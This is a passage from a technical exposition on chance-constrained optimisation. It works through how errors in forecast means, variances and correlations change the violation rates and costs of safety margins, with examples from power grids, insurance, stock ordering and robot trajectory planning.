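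Bienstock and colleagues tested moment errors on a model of the Bonneville grid in the north-western United States, which has 2,866 lines. They aimed for a violation probability of at most 2.27% on each line, which requires a margin of two standard deviations. When the standard deviations of wind power were wrong by 25%, the worst line was overloaded less than 6% of the time. This agrees with the formula, since the margin shrinks to 2/1.25 = 1.6 true standard deviations, which gives 5.5%. When all the means were wrong by 25%, that figure rose to 15%. Each wind farm's standard deviation was 30% of its mean, so a 25% error in the mean was 0.83 standard deviations for a single farm. Across several farms, errors in the same direction can add up while independent fluctuations partly cancel.

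Ignoring uncertainty removes the margin, so a line that the plan loads to its limit is overloaded half the time. In Bienstock and colleagues' simulation of the Polish grid with 20% wind power, this happened to two lines.

### Ignoring correlation

A forecast can have every mean and variance right and still give the wrong margin. If n loads each have a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their total has a variance of

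nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 25 loads and a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the true variance of the total load is 5.8 times what a planner would calculate by assuming independence. The planned margin of 1.64 standard deviations is therefore only 0.68 true standard deviations, and the probability of violating the constraint is about 25% instead of the 5% target.

| Number of loads | True correlation 0.02 | True correlation 0.2 |
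|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 16% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 25% |
| 100 | 17% | 36% |

With 100 loads, a correlation of 0.02 more than triples the number of violations, even though it is too small to notice in most data sets. If the mix of loads stays the same, the planner might do better to estimate the variance of the total directly from past totals.

Positive correlation between two quantities reduces the spread of their difference. For example, the flow between two regions varies less when their demands rise and fall together, so ignoring the correlation makes the margin too wide.

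Bienstock and colleagues assume that wind farms fluctuate independently. They argue that a wind of 10 metres per second cannot travel between farms more than 10 km apart in the 15 minutes between plans. This is plausible for gusts, but a regional forecast error would affect many farms at once.

### Why an estimated mean misses the target half the time

Suppose a planner knows that a Gaussian load has standard deviation σ, estimates its mean from n past observations, and builds capacity equal to the estimate plus 1.64σ. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, point out that the true violation probability exceeds 5% whenever the estimated mean is too low. This happens half the time, however large n is.

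With more data, plans exceed the target violation probability by less, but just as often. An estimate of the mean that is one standard error too low gives a violation probability of 7.8% with 20 observations and 5.2% with 2,000. If the planner also has to estimate the standard deviation, slightly more than half of all plans exceed the target, because a sample standard deviation is more often too low than too high.

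The average violation probability is much more reassuring. The difference between a new load and the sample mean has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), so the probability of a violation, averaged over all possible samples, is

1 − Φ( z/√(1 + 1/n) ).

With 20 observations and a 5% target, the average violation probability is 5.4%. If the estimated mean is one standard error too high, the violation probability is 3.1%, which offsets most of the harm from an estimate that is too low by the same amount. The violation probability exceeds the target half the time, but that frequency counts 5.01% as a miss just like 10%, whereas the average reflects the size of each miss.

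Estimating the standard deviation has a larger effect, especially at strict targets. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, study insurers that must hold enough capital to cover their losses with a stated probability. If an insurer estimates both moments of Gaussian losses by maximum likelihood, its average probability of failure is

1 − Tₙ₋₁( z√[(n − 1)/(n + 1)] ),

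where Tₙ₋₁ is the cumulative probability of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the Gaussian but has heavier tails. With 20 observations the averages are:

| Target | Only the mean estimated | Mean and standard deviation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.42% |

With only ten observations, a target of 0.1% becomes 1.04%, ten times what the insurer intended.

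The formula does not depend on the true moments, so a regulator can calculate the effect without knowing them. It also holds for lognormal losses, which have a much heavier tail, because their logarithms are Gaussian. A heavy tail therefore doesn't necessarily make estimation error more harmful if the insurer knows the family of distributions. The estimation method can matter more. For Weibull losses estimated from ten observations, a 1% target for the probability of violation becomes 5.3% with maximum likelihood and 3.1% with a simpler estimator.

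### Two guarantees and the margins they need

A planner can ask for an average guarantee or a confidence guarantee. Under an average guarantee, violations occur at most 5% of the time, counting the randomness of both the data and the outcome. Under a confidence guarantee, at least 95% of possible data sets lead to a decision with a violation probability of at most 5%.

The average guarantee suits a regulator who oversees many firms, each with its own data. It is less useful to an operator who estimates the mean once and uses that estimate every day for a year. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the operator faces a violation probability of 7.8% all year, with no other estimates to offset the error. This operator has more reason to want the confidence guarantee.

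When firms share data, a misleading sample leaves them all with too little capital at once. Gerrard and Tsanakas give an example of two insurers that pool their data. Pooling makes the insurers' failures positively correlated, but it improves both estimates enough that the probability of both failing does not rise.

Both guarantees need a margin wider than zσ. If the planner knows the standard deviation, the average guarantee needs

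zσ√(1 + 1/n),

which allows for the extra variance of the sample mean. For the confidence guarantee, the planner adds an allowance for an unusually low estimate. The sample mean falls more than 1.64σ/√n below the true mean only 5% of the time, so the margin is

(z + 1.64/√n)σ.

If the standard deviation comes from the same data, the average guarantee replaces z with the corresponding quantile of Student's t-distribution. The confidence guarantee then needs a multiplier that statisticians call a one-sided tolerance factor. For a 5% target and 20 observations, the margins in standard deviations are:

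| Aim | Standard deviation known | Standard deviation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in margin, no guarantee | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 5% on average | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| At most 5%, with 95% confidence | 2.01 | 2.40 |

The confidence guarantee is much more demanding. With the margin of 2.40, the average violation probability is only about 1.5%. With 200 observations, the two margins in the last column fall to 1.66 and 1.84. A wider margin leaves more capacity unused.

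Gerrard and Tsanakas describe two ways to secure the average guarantee. An insurer can aim for a stricter target than the one it has to meet. With 20 observations of Gaussian losses, it would aim for 3.5% to achieve 5%, and for about 1 in 12,000 to achieve 1 in 1,000. Or it can use a predictive distribution, which averages over the parameter values that the data make plausible and is therefore wider than the fitted distribution. With a standard uninformative prior, both methods achieve the target exactly. Gerrard and Tsanakas prefer the predictive distribution for regulation because every firm can then face the same stated target, however much data it has.

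When the decision involves several uncertain quantities, Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour secure the confidence guarantee by tightening the constraint to

μ̂ᵀx + r₁‖x‖ + z√(1 + r₂) √(xᵀΣ̂x) ≤ b.

The error in the estimated mean has length at most r₁, and the relative error in the variance of the total is at most r₂. Each bound holds with probability 1 − β, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − 2β. Both r₁ and r₂ shrink to zero as the data accumulate.

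The covariance part of the proof treats the decision x as fixed before the data arrive. An optimiser chooses x afterwards and favours decisions whose variance the data happen to understate, so the stated confidence may be too high. An earlier version, *Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2019), avoids this problem by bounding the error of the whole covariance matrix, which covers every decision at once. However, that bound does not shrink to zero with more data. Another solution would be to estimate the final margin from fresh data.

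### When only the moments are known

All these margins assume a Gaussian distribution. A planner who knows only the mean and standard deviation needs a multiplier that works for every distribution with those moments.

Let Y be the number of standard deviations by which the outcome exceeds its mean. For any positive u, an outcome with Y ≥ k also has (Y + u)² ≥ (k + u)². Since (Y + u)² averages 1 + u²,

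Prob( Y ≥ k ) ≤ (1 + u²)/(k + u)².

The bound is lowest at u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). This is Cantelli's inequality. Setting the bound equal to α gives the multiplier

k = √[(1 − α)/α],

or 4.36 for a 5% target, compared with 1.64 for a Gaussian. No smaller multiplier works for every distribution. If the outcome is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean with probability 5% and 0.23 below it otherwise, any smaller margin fails 5% of the time, and raising the probability of the high outcome very slightly breaks the constraint.

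Knowing something about a distribution's shape reduces the multiplier considerably. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) gives formulas for single-peaked distributions, with or without symmetry. The last column of the table shows the highest possible violation probability when a planner uses the Gaussian margin of 1.64 and the moments are exactly right.

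| What the planner knows about the shape | Multiplier at 5% | Multiplier at 0.1% | Highest violation probability with a margin of 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.64 | 3.09 | 5% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2.11 | 14.9 | 8.2% |
| Single peak | 2.81 | 21.1 | 12% |
| Nothing | 4.36 | 31.6 | 27% |

At a 0.1% target, even the multiplier for a symmetric distribution with a single peak is nearly five times the Gaussian one, because the mean and variance only loosely constrain the probability of events that rare. The control software in *A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2024) therefore makes the multiplier depend on what the user assumes about the distribution.

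Roald and colleagues compared the multipliers on a standard test grid, using a year of forecast errors from the Austrian grid operator and a 10% target. With the Gaussian margin, no constraint had a violation probability above 11%. Among the constraints that limited the plan, the average violation probability was 7% with the margin for symmetric single-peaked distributions, 3% with the margin for all single-peaked distributions and 0.25% with the margin for all distributions. A statistical test rejected the Gaussian distribution for most constraints, but the Gaussian margin was very close to the margin calculated from the data on the constraint where they compared the two. Each line's flow combines many forecast errors, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution.

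This result supports the Gaussian margin for moderate targets on large grids. It doesn't test moment errors, because the moments and the violations came from the same data. A good fit at 10% is also weak evidence about the tail at 0.1%.

Bienstock and colleagues found that skewness did more harm than heavy tails when the target violation probability was 2.27%. The worst line's violation probability reached 4.6% when wind power followed a strongly skewed Weibull distribution, but only 1.7% with a heavy-tailed t-distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution can have less probability than a Gaussian just beyond two standard deviations, because more of its variance comes from extreme outcomes. The same distribution would produce more violations than a Gaussian at a much stricter target.

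### Constraints that allow for error in the moments

A planner can require the constraint to hold for every mean and covariance matrix in a plausible set, instead of correcting the margin for a particular sample size. For Gaussian outcomes, Bienstock and colleagues add the largest plausible error in the mean to the left-hand side of the constraint and use the largest plausible variance in the margin.

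The planner can set a budget for the total error, because assuming that every forecast is wrong in the worst direction at once would be very cautious. Suppose ten independent wind farms each have a standard deviation of σ, and each predicted mean could be off by 0.2σ. The ordinary margin for a 5% chance of violation is 5.2σ. Full protection against errors in the means adds 2σ, but a budget that lets only three farms have their largest error adds 0.6σ. *A Robust Approach to Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Renewable Generation* (2015) uses separate budgets for errors in the means and in the variances. Neither budget protects against the error of treating correlated outputs as independent.

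Delage and Ye, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allow for uncertainty in the shape and the moments together. Their set has two parameters. The true mean of any total can differ from the estimate by at most √γ₁ estimated standard deviations, and the average squared distance from the estimated mean can be at most γ₂ times the estimated variance. Zhang, Jiang and Shen show that a linear chance constraint holds for every distribution in this set exactly when the multiplier is at least

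√γ₁ + √[ (γ₂ − γ₁)(1 − α)/α ] if γ₁ ≤ αγ₂, and √(γ₂/α) otherwise.

Their example is a hospital that assigns operations of uncertain length to operating rooms and wants each room to finish on time with a stated probability. With γ₁ = 0.04, γ₂ = 1.2 and a 5% limit on the probability of overrunning, the multiplier is 4.90, compared with 4.36 when the moments are exact. If the hospital knew that the durations were Gaussian, the same allowance for moment error would raise the multiplier from 1.64 to 1.97. Most of the 4.90 is therefore needed because the shape of the distribution is unknown.

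The second case in the formula arises because γ₂ limits the error in the mean and the spread together. Once the error in the mean reaches √(αγ₂) standard deviations, a larger error would not make the worst case worse, because the spread would have to shrink too much.

Comden, Zamzam and Bernstein (2021), in *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization*, warn that the guarantee from the multiplier 4.36 no longer holds once sample moments replace the true ones. Suppose demand is 200 on 10% of days and 100 on the rest. A sample of 20 days has a 12% chance of containing no high-demand day. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the planner sets capacity at 100, which demand exceeds on 10% of days. If the sample contains even one high-demand day, the formula gives a capacity of at least 200, and demand never exceeds it. Averaged over samples, the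 violation probability is only 1.2%, but the constraint fails for 12% of samples.

Comden and colleagues also object to methods that require a separate confidence level. A 5% target with 95% confidence allows a total violation probability of almost 10% in principle, because nothing limits the violations in the remaining 5% of samples. Their method accounts for sampling error within the original target. It needs known bounds on the outcomes and, for a 5% target, at least 25 observations, though they also give a version that relaxes the requirement for known bounds.

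### Several limits at once

A power grid must keep every line within its limit, and a car must avoid every obstacle throughout its journey. If ten independent limits each have a 5% probability of being violated, the probability that at least one is violated is about 40%. A joint chance constraint limits this overall probability.

Calculating that probability exactly is difficult, so planners often rely on Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one event happens is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, however the events are correlated. Keeping the probability of violating each of ten limits at or below 0.5% therefore meets a joint target of 5%.

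Splitting a 5% violation allowance equally among ten limits gives each limit 0.5%. If the violations are independent, the joint probability is 4.9%, so the split uses almost the whole allowance. If they always happen together, the joint probability is 0.5%, a tenth of what is allowed. The Gaussian multiplier on the standard deviation rises from 1.64 for one limit to 2.58 for ten and 3.29 for a hundred. The multiplier that covers all distributions rises from 4.36 to 14.1 and 44.7, which few practical problems can accommodate.

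Splitting the target also makes errors in the standard deviation more harmful, because each limit has a stricter target. If every predicted standard deviation is 20% too low, each violation probability rises from 0.5% to 2.0%. With ten independent limits, the joint probability is then 18%, about twice the 9.4% that the same error causes with a single limit.

The shares of risk need not be equal. A limit far from the plan needs hardly any, which leaves more for the others. Choosing the plan and the shares together usually makes the problem non-convex, so some methods alternate between the two. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour find a simpler way to save risk around obstacles. A vehicle is clear of an obstacle if it is on the outer side of any one face, so the plan can pick one face per obstacle at each moment and give the others no share, whereas their 2019 method divides the risk equally among all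 the faces.

A simulation of the 2021 method used a robot that had to pass two walls in uncertain positions. The robot was safe at each time step if it was on the correct side of either wall, and the target was a joint violation probability of at most 5% over ten steps. Splitting the 5% equally over the steps and both walls would allow 0.25% for each constraint, whereas relying on one wall at a time allows 0.5%. The robot estimated the moments from 1,259 samples of each wall's position. In 100 repetitions, plans with the enlarged margins had a violation probability of about 1% to 2%, compared with about 4.8% for plans that used the exact moments. A third method, which required the path to be safe for every sampled wall position, had a violation probability of at most 1% and kept further from the walls.

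## What a misplaced safety margin costs

A safety margin that is too narrow causes constraint violations, and one that is too wide costs money. The extra cost is proportional to the error in the margin, whereas regret in a smooth problem is proportional to the square of the error.

Suppose a grid operator buys reserve capacity a day ahead at 10 per MW. The next day's power shortage is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 100 MW, and the reserve must cover it with 99% probability. The operator needs 2.326 × 100 = 232.6 MW, which costs 2,326. If the forecast overstates the standard deviation by 20%, the operator buys 279.2 MW and pays 465 more. A 10% overstatement adds 233, half as much.

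Understating the standard deviation by 20% saves 465 and raises the violation probability from 1% to 3.1%.

### The shadow price

When a constraint binds, the cost still slopes downwards at the best decision, and only the constraint stops the decision-maker from going further. A wrong margin shifts the boundary, which moves the decision up or down that slope.

The shadow price λ is the rise in the optimal cost for each unit by which the limit tightens. For the Gaussian constraint m + zs ≤ b, where m and s are the true mean and standard deviation of the total at the best decision and m̂ and ŝ are the predicted ones,

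C(x̂) − C(x*) ≈ λ × [ (m̂ − m) + z(ŝ − s) ].

The bracketed term is the error in the boundary's position. In the reserve example λ is 10, and the formula is exact. Errors in moments that enter only the objective still have a second-order effect, because they move the decision along the boundary, and the objective is flat in that direction at the optimum. If the constraint is slack, λ is zero and a small error in the margin causes no regret. In a linear programme, an error in the covariance matrix causes no regret through the objective, but in a constraint it moves the boundary and, with it, the optimal corner.

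The stock-ordering problem shows the difference. The seller with the 95% contract orders 132.9 units instead of 125.6. One more unit then raises the expected cost by 10 × 0.95 − 9 = 0.5, which is the shadow price. The table gives the regret from overstating the standard deviation of 20:

| Overstatement | Regret without the contract | Regret with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.07 | 0.89 |
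| 5 units | 1.6 | 5.5 |

Making the error five times as large multiplies the regret by about 23 without the contract and by about 6 with it. The second figure is slightly above 5 because the cost also curves.

A shadow price holds only near the point where we calculate it. If the grid operator can buy 250 MW at 10 per MW but must pay 30 per MW beyond that, overstating the standard deviation by 20% costs about 1,050, while understating it by 20% still saves only 465.

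### Regret when the plan breaks the limit

The operator who understates the standard deviation has a regret of −465. Ranking forecasters by regret alone would favour the forecaster who ignores uncertainty altogether. There are three common ways to correct the measure.

The simplest approach is to report cost and violations separately. The size of violations can matter as much as their frequency. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) reports both for five generators that must meet demand under an emissions cap. Forecast errors have a 2.3% chance of pushing the cheapest plan over the cap, and the expected overshoot is 3.6 tonnes of CO₂. Separate reporting avoids having to set a penalty for violations, but it can't rank two forecasters when one leads to cheaper plans and the other to safer ones.

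The share of infeasible plans and the average regret must cover the same cases. In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) report average regret only for feasible plans, alongside the share that are infeasible, and warn that this average can mislead. For example, a forecaster with 10 feasible plans out of 100 and no regret on those 10 would score better on regret than one with 95 feasible plans and an average regret of 4%.

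Mandi and colleagues tested three problems. Two involved choosing among 50 items under three capacity limits, with either the items' weights or the capacities unknown. In the third, a factory bought ore of uncertain metal content from ten suppliers and needed fixed amounts of copper and zinc. Forecasting models trained on squared error, which leaves no safety margin, produced infeasible plans in 33%, 60% and 53% of cases. They also trained models on a weighted average of two losses, one that penalises plans that break the true limits and one that penalises forecasts that rule out the true best plan. With 80% of the weight on the first loss, the infeasible shares fell to 6%, 4% and 18%, but the regret of the feasible plans rose.

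The second repair is to charge a penalty for each violation. Suppose each missing MW of reserve costs 1,000:

| Predicted standard deviation | Cost of reserve | Violation probability | Average shortage (MW) | Cost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,861 | 3.1% | 1.22 | 3,084 |
| 100 (correct) | 2,326 | 1.0% | 0.34 | 2,665 |
| 120 | 2,792 | 0.26% | 0.08 | 2,870 |

With the penalty, understating the standard deviation costs 419 and overstating it costs 205, so the forecast that was cheaper before is now the worse one. The problem is again a stock-ordering problem, and the effect of a small error again grows with the square of its size.

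This works because a penalty of 1,000, which is the price of reserve divided by the 1% target, makes that target optimal. With a penalty of 500, the cheapest purchase would leave a 2% chance of shortage. The forecast of 80 would then cost 2,473 and the correct forecast 2,496, so the regret would be negative again unless we also changed the benchmark to the cheapest purchase under the new penalty. The optimal target under a given shortage price can therefore be very different from the one in the rules. *Refinement of Reliability Grid Codes in the Provision of Ancillary Services* (2026) simulates a reserve market where wind farms and electric cars offer cheap but less reliable reserves, and finds that the total cost is lowest at a reliability threshold of 84%.

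Setting the penalty very high doesn't solve the problem. Mandi and colleagues tried this with an earlier training method on the ore-buying problem. The share of infeasible plans varied across runs from almost none to about 99%, and the average regret of the feasible plans was above 850%.

The third repair is to correct the plan once the outcome is known and measure the final cost. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) defines "post-hoc regret" as the cost of the corrected plan, plus a penalty for the correction, minus the cost of the best plan given the outcome. If the grid operator can always buy emergency power for 1,000 per MW, the costs are those in the last column of the table. An operator who knew the shortage in advance would pay 399 on average. The correct forecast therefore has a post-hoc regret of 2,266, all of which is perfect-information gap. The differences between forecasts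 remain 419 and 205.

The correction has to be realistic. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* uses a correction rule that respects the application's limits on changing a plan, but adds no separate charge for the change. If last-minute changes are disruptive, leaving out that charge makes careless plans look too good. A correction may also be cheap. If emergency power cost only 200 per MW, the cheapest plan would run short 5% of the time, so a 1% requirement would need a justification other than cost.

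### When a small error has a large effect

The shadow price can be far higher than any price in the problem. Suppose plants A and B may together produce at most 100 MW. A costs 30 per MW and B costs 10, but only 90% of B's output reaches the town they supply. The town's demand has a mean of 80 MW and a standard deviation of 6.45 MW, so a 1% target requires a margin of 15 MW. The operator must choose outputs x for A and y for B such that

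x + y ≤ 100 and x + 0.9y ≥ 95.

The cheapest plan produces 50 MW at each plant and costs 2,000. Delivering one more MW to the town requires moving 10 MW of production from B to A, because each MW moved adds only 0.1 MW to the delivery. The shadow price is therefore 10 × (30 − 10) = 200 per MW.

| Error in the standard deviation | Required delivery (MW) | Output of A | Output of B | Cost | True violation probability |
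|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 93.5 | 35 | 65 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| +10% | 96.5 | 65 | 35 | 2,300 | 0.5% |
| +30% | 99.5 | 95 | 5 | 2,900 | 0.1% |
| +40% | 101 | – | – | No feasible plan | – |

The boundaries of the two constraints are nearly parallel and the feasible plans lie in a narrow wedge between them, so a small shift in one boundary moves the tip of the wedge a long way. A 10% error in the standard deviation changes the cost by 15%, and overstating it by more than a third leaves no feasible plan. A margin that covers every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would be 9.95 standard deviations, or 64 MW, which also leaves no feasible plan.

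When two limits are nearly parallel, a small change in one can move the best decision a long way with little effect on profit. Suppose a firm earns 10 per unit of x and 10.5 per unit of y, and its limits are x + y ≤ 100 and x + 1.1y ≤ 105. The best plan is again 50 of each. Lowering the second limit by 1 changes the plan to 60 of x and 40 of y, but profit falls only from 1,025 to 1,020. Both limits are ceilings here, so the firm can satisfy them by producing less.

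The slack and extra cost of a safe plan set an upper limit on the shadow price. Suppose a safe plan exceeds the requirement by S units and costs D more than the best plan. If the requirement tightens by t, the planner can put a weight of t/S on the safe plan and the rest on the best plan. In a convex problem, this mixture meets the tighter requirement and costs at most tD/S more, so the shadow price is at most D/S. For the two plants, the safest plan uses only A, has 5 MW to spare and costs 1,000 more, so the limit is 200, which equals the actual shadow price. A planner can calculate this limit before relying on a forecast, and a high value is a warning that small errors in the margin could be expensive.

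When the forecast leaves no feasible plan, regret is undefined. Nguyen and colleagues then assign a fixed failure cost or use a fallback decision. The average regret depends heavily on the number they choose, so reporting how often forecasts leave no feasible plan is also useful.

### The stability theorems of Henrion and Römisch

René Henrion and Werner Römisch studied how far a wrong distribution can change the solution of a chance-constrained programme. Their main problem is

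minimise g(x) over x in X, subject to Prob( ξ ≤ h(x) ) ≥ p.

Here ξ is a list of uncertain quantities, such as the demand in each hour, and h(x) is the capacity that decision x provides for each of them. The probability covers all the quantities jointly. The forecast error is mostly measured by the Kolmogorov distance d, the largest difference between the two joint cumulative distribution functions.

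*Metric regularity and quantitative stability in stochastic programs with probabilistic constraints* (Henrion and Römisch, 1999) assumes two conditions on the true problem. The first is metric regularity, which means that if a decision falls slightly short of the required probability, another decision that meets it lies within a distance proportional to the shortfall. In the reserve example, an operator with a 1.1% chance of shortage needs only 3.6 MW more to reach 1%. The second is a growth condition on the cost of feasible decisions. Under metric regularity, the optimal cost changes at most in proportion to the forecast error. If the growth condition also holds, the decision moves at most in proportion to the square root of that error.

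For convex problems, these conditions can be replaced with ones that are easier to check. The required probability p must be high enough to affect the best decision, but low enough that some decision satisfies the constraint with probability greater than p. The second requirement is the Slater condition. The 1999 result covers only solutions near the original ones.

*Hölder and Lipschitz stability of solution sets in programs with probabilistic constraints* (Henrion and Römisch, 2004) removes that restriction and does not need the constraint to affect the best decision. It assumes that g is convex, X is closed and convex, each component of h is concave, and the true distribution has a convexity property that Gaussian distributions share. If the set of best decisions is also non-empty and bounded and the Slater condition holds, there is a constant L such that, for every forecast close enough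 to the truth, an optimal decision exists and the optimal cost changes by at most Ld. Since g contains no uncertain quantities, the plug-in decision costs what the planner expected, so the regret lies between −Ld and Ld.

The decision can move faster than the cost. A bound proportional to d is a Lipschitz rate, and a bound proportional to √d is a Hölder rate of ½. For a convex quadratic or linear g, a linear h and a set X with flat sides, the results are:

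| Situation | Change in the best decision | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Several uncertain quantities, any forecast | At most proportional to √d | A power of the true cumulative distribution function is strongly convex near the solution |
| One uncertain quantity, any forecast | At most proportional to d | None |
| Several uncertain quantities, smooth distributions | At most proportional to a larger distance that also compares slopes | As in the first row; the constraint affects the solution, and the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent |

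Gaussian distributions satisfy the smoothness condition. Henrion and Römisch prove the strong convexity condition for Gaussians with independent components, but note that a proof for correlated components appears much harder. Their proof therefore does not cover true distributions with correlated components.

An example shows that the square root is sometimes unavoidable. Two independent quantities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Capacities x₁ and x₂ must cover both with a probability of at least 50%, and the cost is (x₁ + x₂ − √2)². The only optimal decision sets both capacities to 0.707. If the forecast places both quantities 0.01 too low, any split of the same total looks optimal as long as each capacity is within 0.119 of 0.707. Each capacity can therefore be wrong by about twelve times the error in the means, yet the cost stays at zero and the true probability is at worst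 48.6%, 1.4 percentage points too low.

In their simulations, both uncertain quantities are Gaussian. Fitting a Gaussian distribution to past data gave decisions whose error was proportional to d. Using the past observations themselves as the distribution gave larger errors in the worst cases, in line with the square-root rate. A forecast consisting of a mean and a covariance matrix therefore avoids the square-root rate, provided that the true distribution is Gaussian too.

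The Slater condition is essential. In another example, two capacities can total at most 1.5, and only plans that use all of it meet the required probability. Shifting both uncertain quantities upwards, however slightly, leaves no feasible plan. Mixing in a tiny share of another distribution leaves only one feasible plan, with capacities of 0.75 and 0.75, while the true best plan is 1 and 0.5. *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2025) gives a similar example for a problem with several stages. As a remedy, *Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations* (2025) proposes replacing the problem with an approximation built from versions whose required probabilities are slightly shifted.

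Even with slack, the theorems guarantee little when the target is strict. In the reserve example, a forecast at a Kolmogorov distance of 0.01 could differ by having 1% of the probability moved to arbitrarily large shortages, and then no finite reserve would meet the target. The guarantee can therefore hold only for distances below 0.01, and an error of about 4% in the standard deviation already produces that distance. For larger errors in the moments of a Gaussian forecast, the shadow price gives a more useful estimate.

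### Power dispatch

*Distribution Sensitivity for Certain Classes of Chance-Constrained Models* (Römisch and Schultz, 1991) applies an earlier version of this theory to a power company's daily plan. The company trades electricity under a contract and runs thermal power stations and pumped storage plants, which pump water uphill when power is plentiful and release it later. It must meet uncertain demand in every hour or half-hour with a stated joint probability. Fuel costs are quadratic, and contract costs are linear.

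Römisch and Schultz prove that the optimal cost changes at most in proportion to the Kolmogorov distance between the predicted and true demand distributions, if that distance is small. This result holds if the problem has the convexity property and some plan exceeds the required probability. It also holds if demand has a density bounded away from zero near the optimum and no optimal plan uses the company's full capacity all day. They argue that the capacity condition always holds in practice, because demand is lower at night and some station then has capacity to spare. Even with spare capacity at night, however, the constants in the bound may be very large if the evening peak leaves almost none.

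Under the first set of conditions, the output plan of the thermal stations changes at most in proportion to the square root of the distance. The quadratic fuel costs satisfy the growth condition this bound requires. The bound doesn't cover the storage plants or the contract, whose costs have no such curvature. An operator who compares two forecasts may therefore see quite different schedules with almost the same cost.

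*Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) measures these effects on model grids by keeping a plan fixed while changing the true standard deviations. When they are half the assumed size, the plan satisfies its constraints more than 95% of the time, and when they are 1.5 times the assumed size, violations become more frequent.

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow for Distribution Systems* (2018) measures both cost and violations on a local grid where the variance is uncertain. Protecting against a range of variances reduced voltage violations in 750 simulated cases and raised the expected cost moderately. The cost was more sensitive to the target violation probability than to the width of that range. This may be because, under the Gaussian formula, tightening the target from 5% to 1% widens the margin by 41%, as much as overstating the standard deviation by 41% would.

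A poor statistical fit can produce both kinds of failure. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam, 2025) compares two ways of modelling wind forecast errors as mixtures of Gaussian distributions. The usual method fits one joint distribution to the errors at all the wind farms, then derives the error in each constraint from it. The paper's method first calculates the combined errors that enter each constraint, then fits a distribution to them. The two methods give identical results with a single Gaussian, so the choice matters only for other distributions.

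Yi and colleagues simulated errors on a grid with 118 nodes, using a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The target was 5%, but the most frequently violated constraint failed about 20% of the time with the joint fit and slightly less than 10% with the direct fit. On a Polish grid with 2,746 nodes and 50 wind farms, the joint fit left no feasible plan in any of ten runs, while the direct fit produced feasible plans. An example with five wind farms suggests how this can happen, since the main component of the joint fit had a standard deviation of 37 for the total error, compared with 2 for the direct fit. The paper doesn't compare the costs of the two methods.

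*End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026) also reports costs, comparing reserves based on the sample covariance matrix with reserves based on a matrix trained to lower dispatch costs. Both methods scale their reserves to cover 95% of a set of past cases, which removes errors in the overall size of the margin but not in its shape.

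| Covariance matrix | Reserve (MW) | Cost per hour | Coverage in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,572 | $100,012 | 98.0% |
| Trained on cost | 956 | $95,471 | 96.7% |

Some of the saving could come from the lower coverage. But at a stricter setting, the trained matrix covers 98.2% of new cases for $95,981 an hour, which is still 4% cheaper than the sample matrix at almost the same coverage. Ignoring the correlations costs $99,944, nearly the same as using the sample matrix.

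In the same results, extra reliability costs more as coverage rises. With the sample matrix, raising coverage from 94.9% to 98.0% costs $826 an hour, and raising it another 1.5 percentage points costs a further $1,489. An error that makes the margin too wide is therefore most expensive for operators who already aim for very few violations.

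## When a calibrated but coarse forecast is enough

A forecast can be calibrated and still lump together situations that differ. Suppose a shop's demand has a mean of 88 on quiet days and 112 on busy days, with a standard deviation of 16 on both. If the two kinds of day are equally common, demand over all days has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A seller who can't tell the days apart might forecast this overall distribution every morning. The forecast is calibrated because demand over all days follows it, but it is coarse because it matches neither kind of day.

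### Why acting on a calibrated forecast is optimal

No rule that uses only a calibrated forecast can beat the plug-in decision. Simeone proves this by considering all the occasions when the forecaster issues a particular distribution Q. A rule that uses only the forecast makes the same decision x on all of them. Because the forecast is calibrated, outcomes on these occasions follow Q, so the average cost is E_Q[c(x, ξ)], which the plug-in decision minimises by definition. The same holds for every other distribution the forecaster issues, and therefore for the average over all occasions.

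Calibration also makes the predicted cost of the plug-in decision correct on average, so the decision-maker can budget from it. However, the proof doesn't cover decision rules that use more information than the forecast contains. For example, a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution is perfectly calibrated, but can still lead to far worse decisions than a better-informed person would make.

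### Miscalibration and missing detail

The average regret of any forecast has two parts. Let P be the true distribution in a given situation, Q the forecast, and R the actual distribution of outcomes over all occasions with the forecast Q. Write x_P, x_Q and x_R for the best decisions under each, and C_P and C_R for the expected costs under P and R. Averaging C_P over all occasions with the same forecast gives C_R, so

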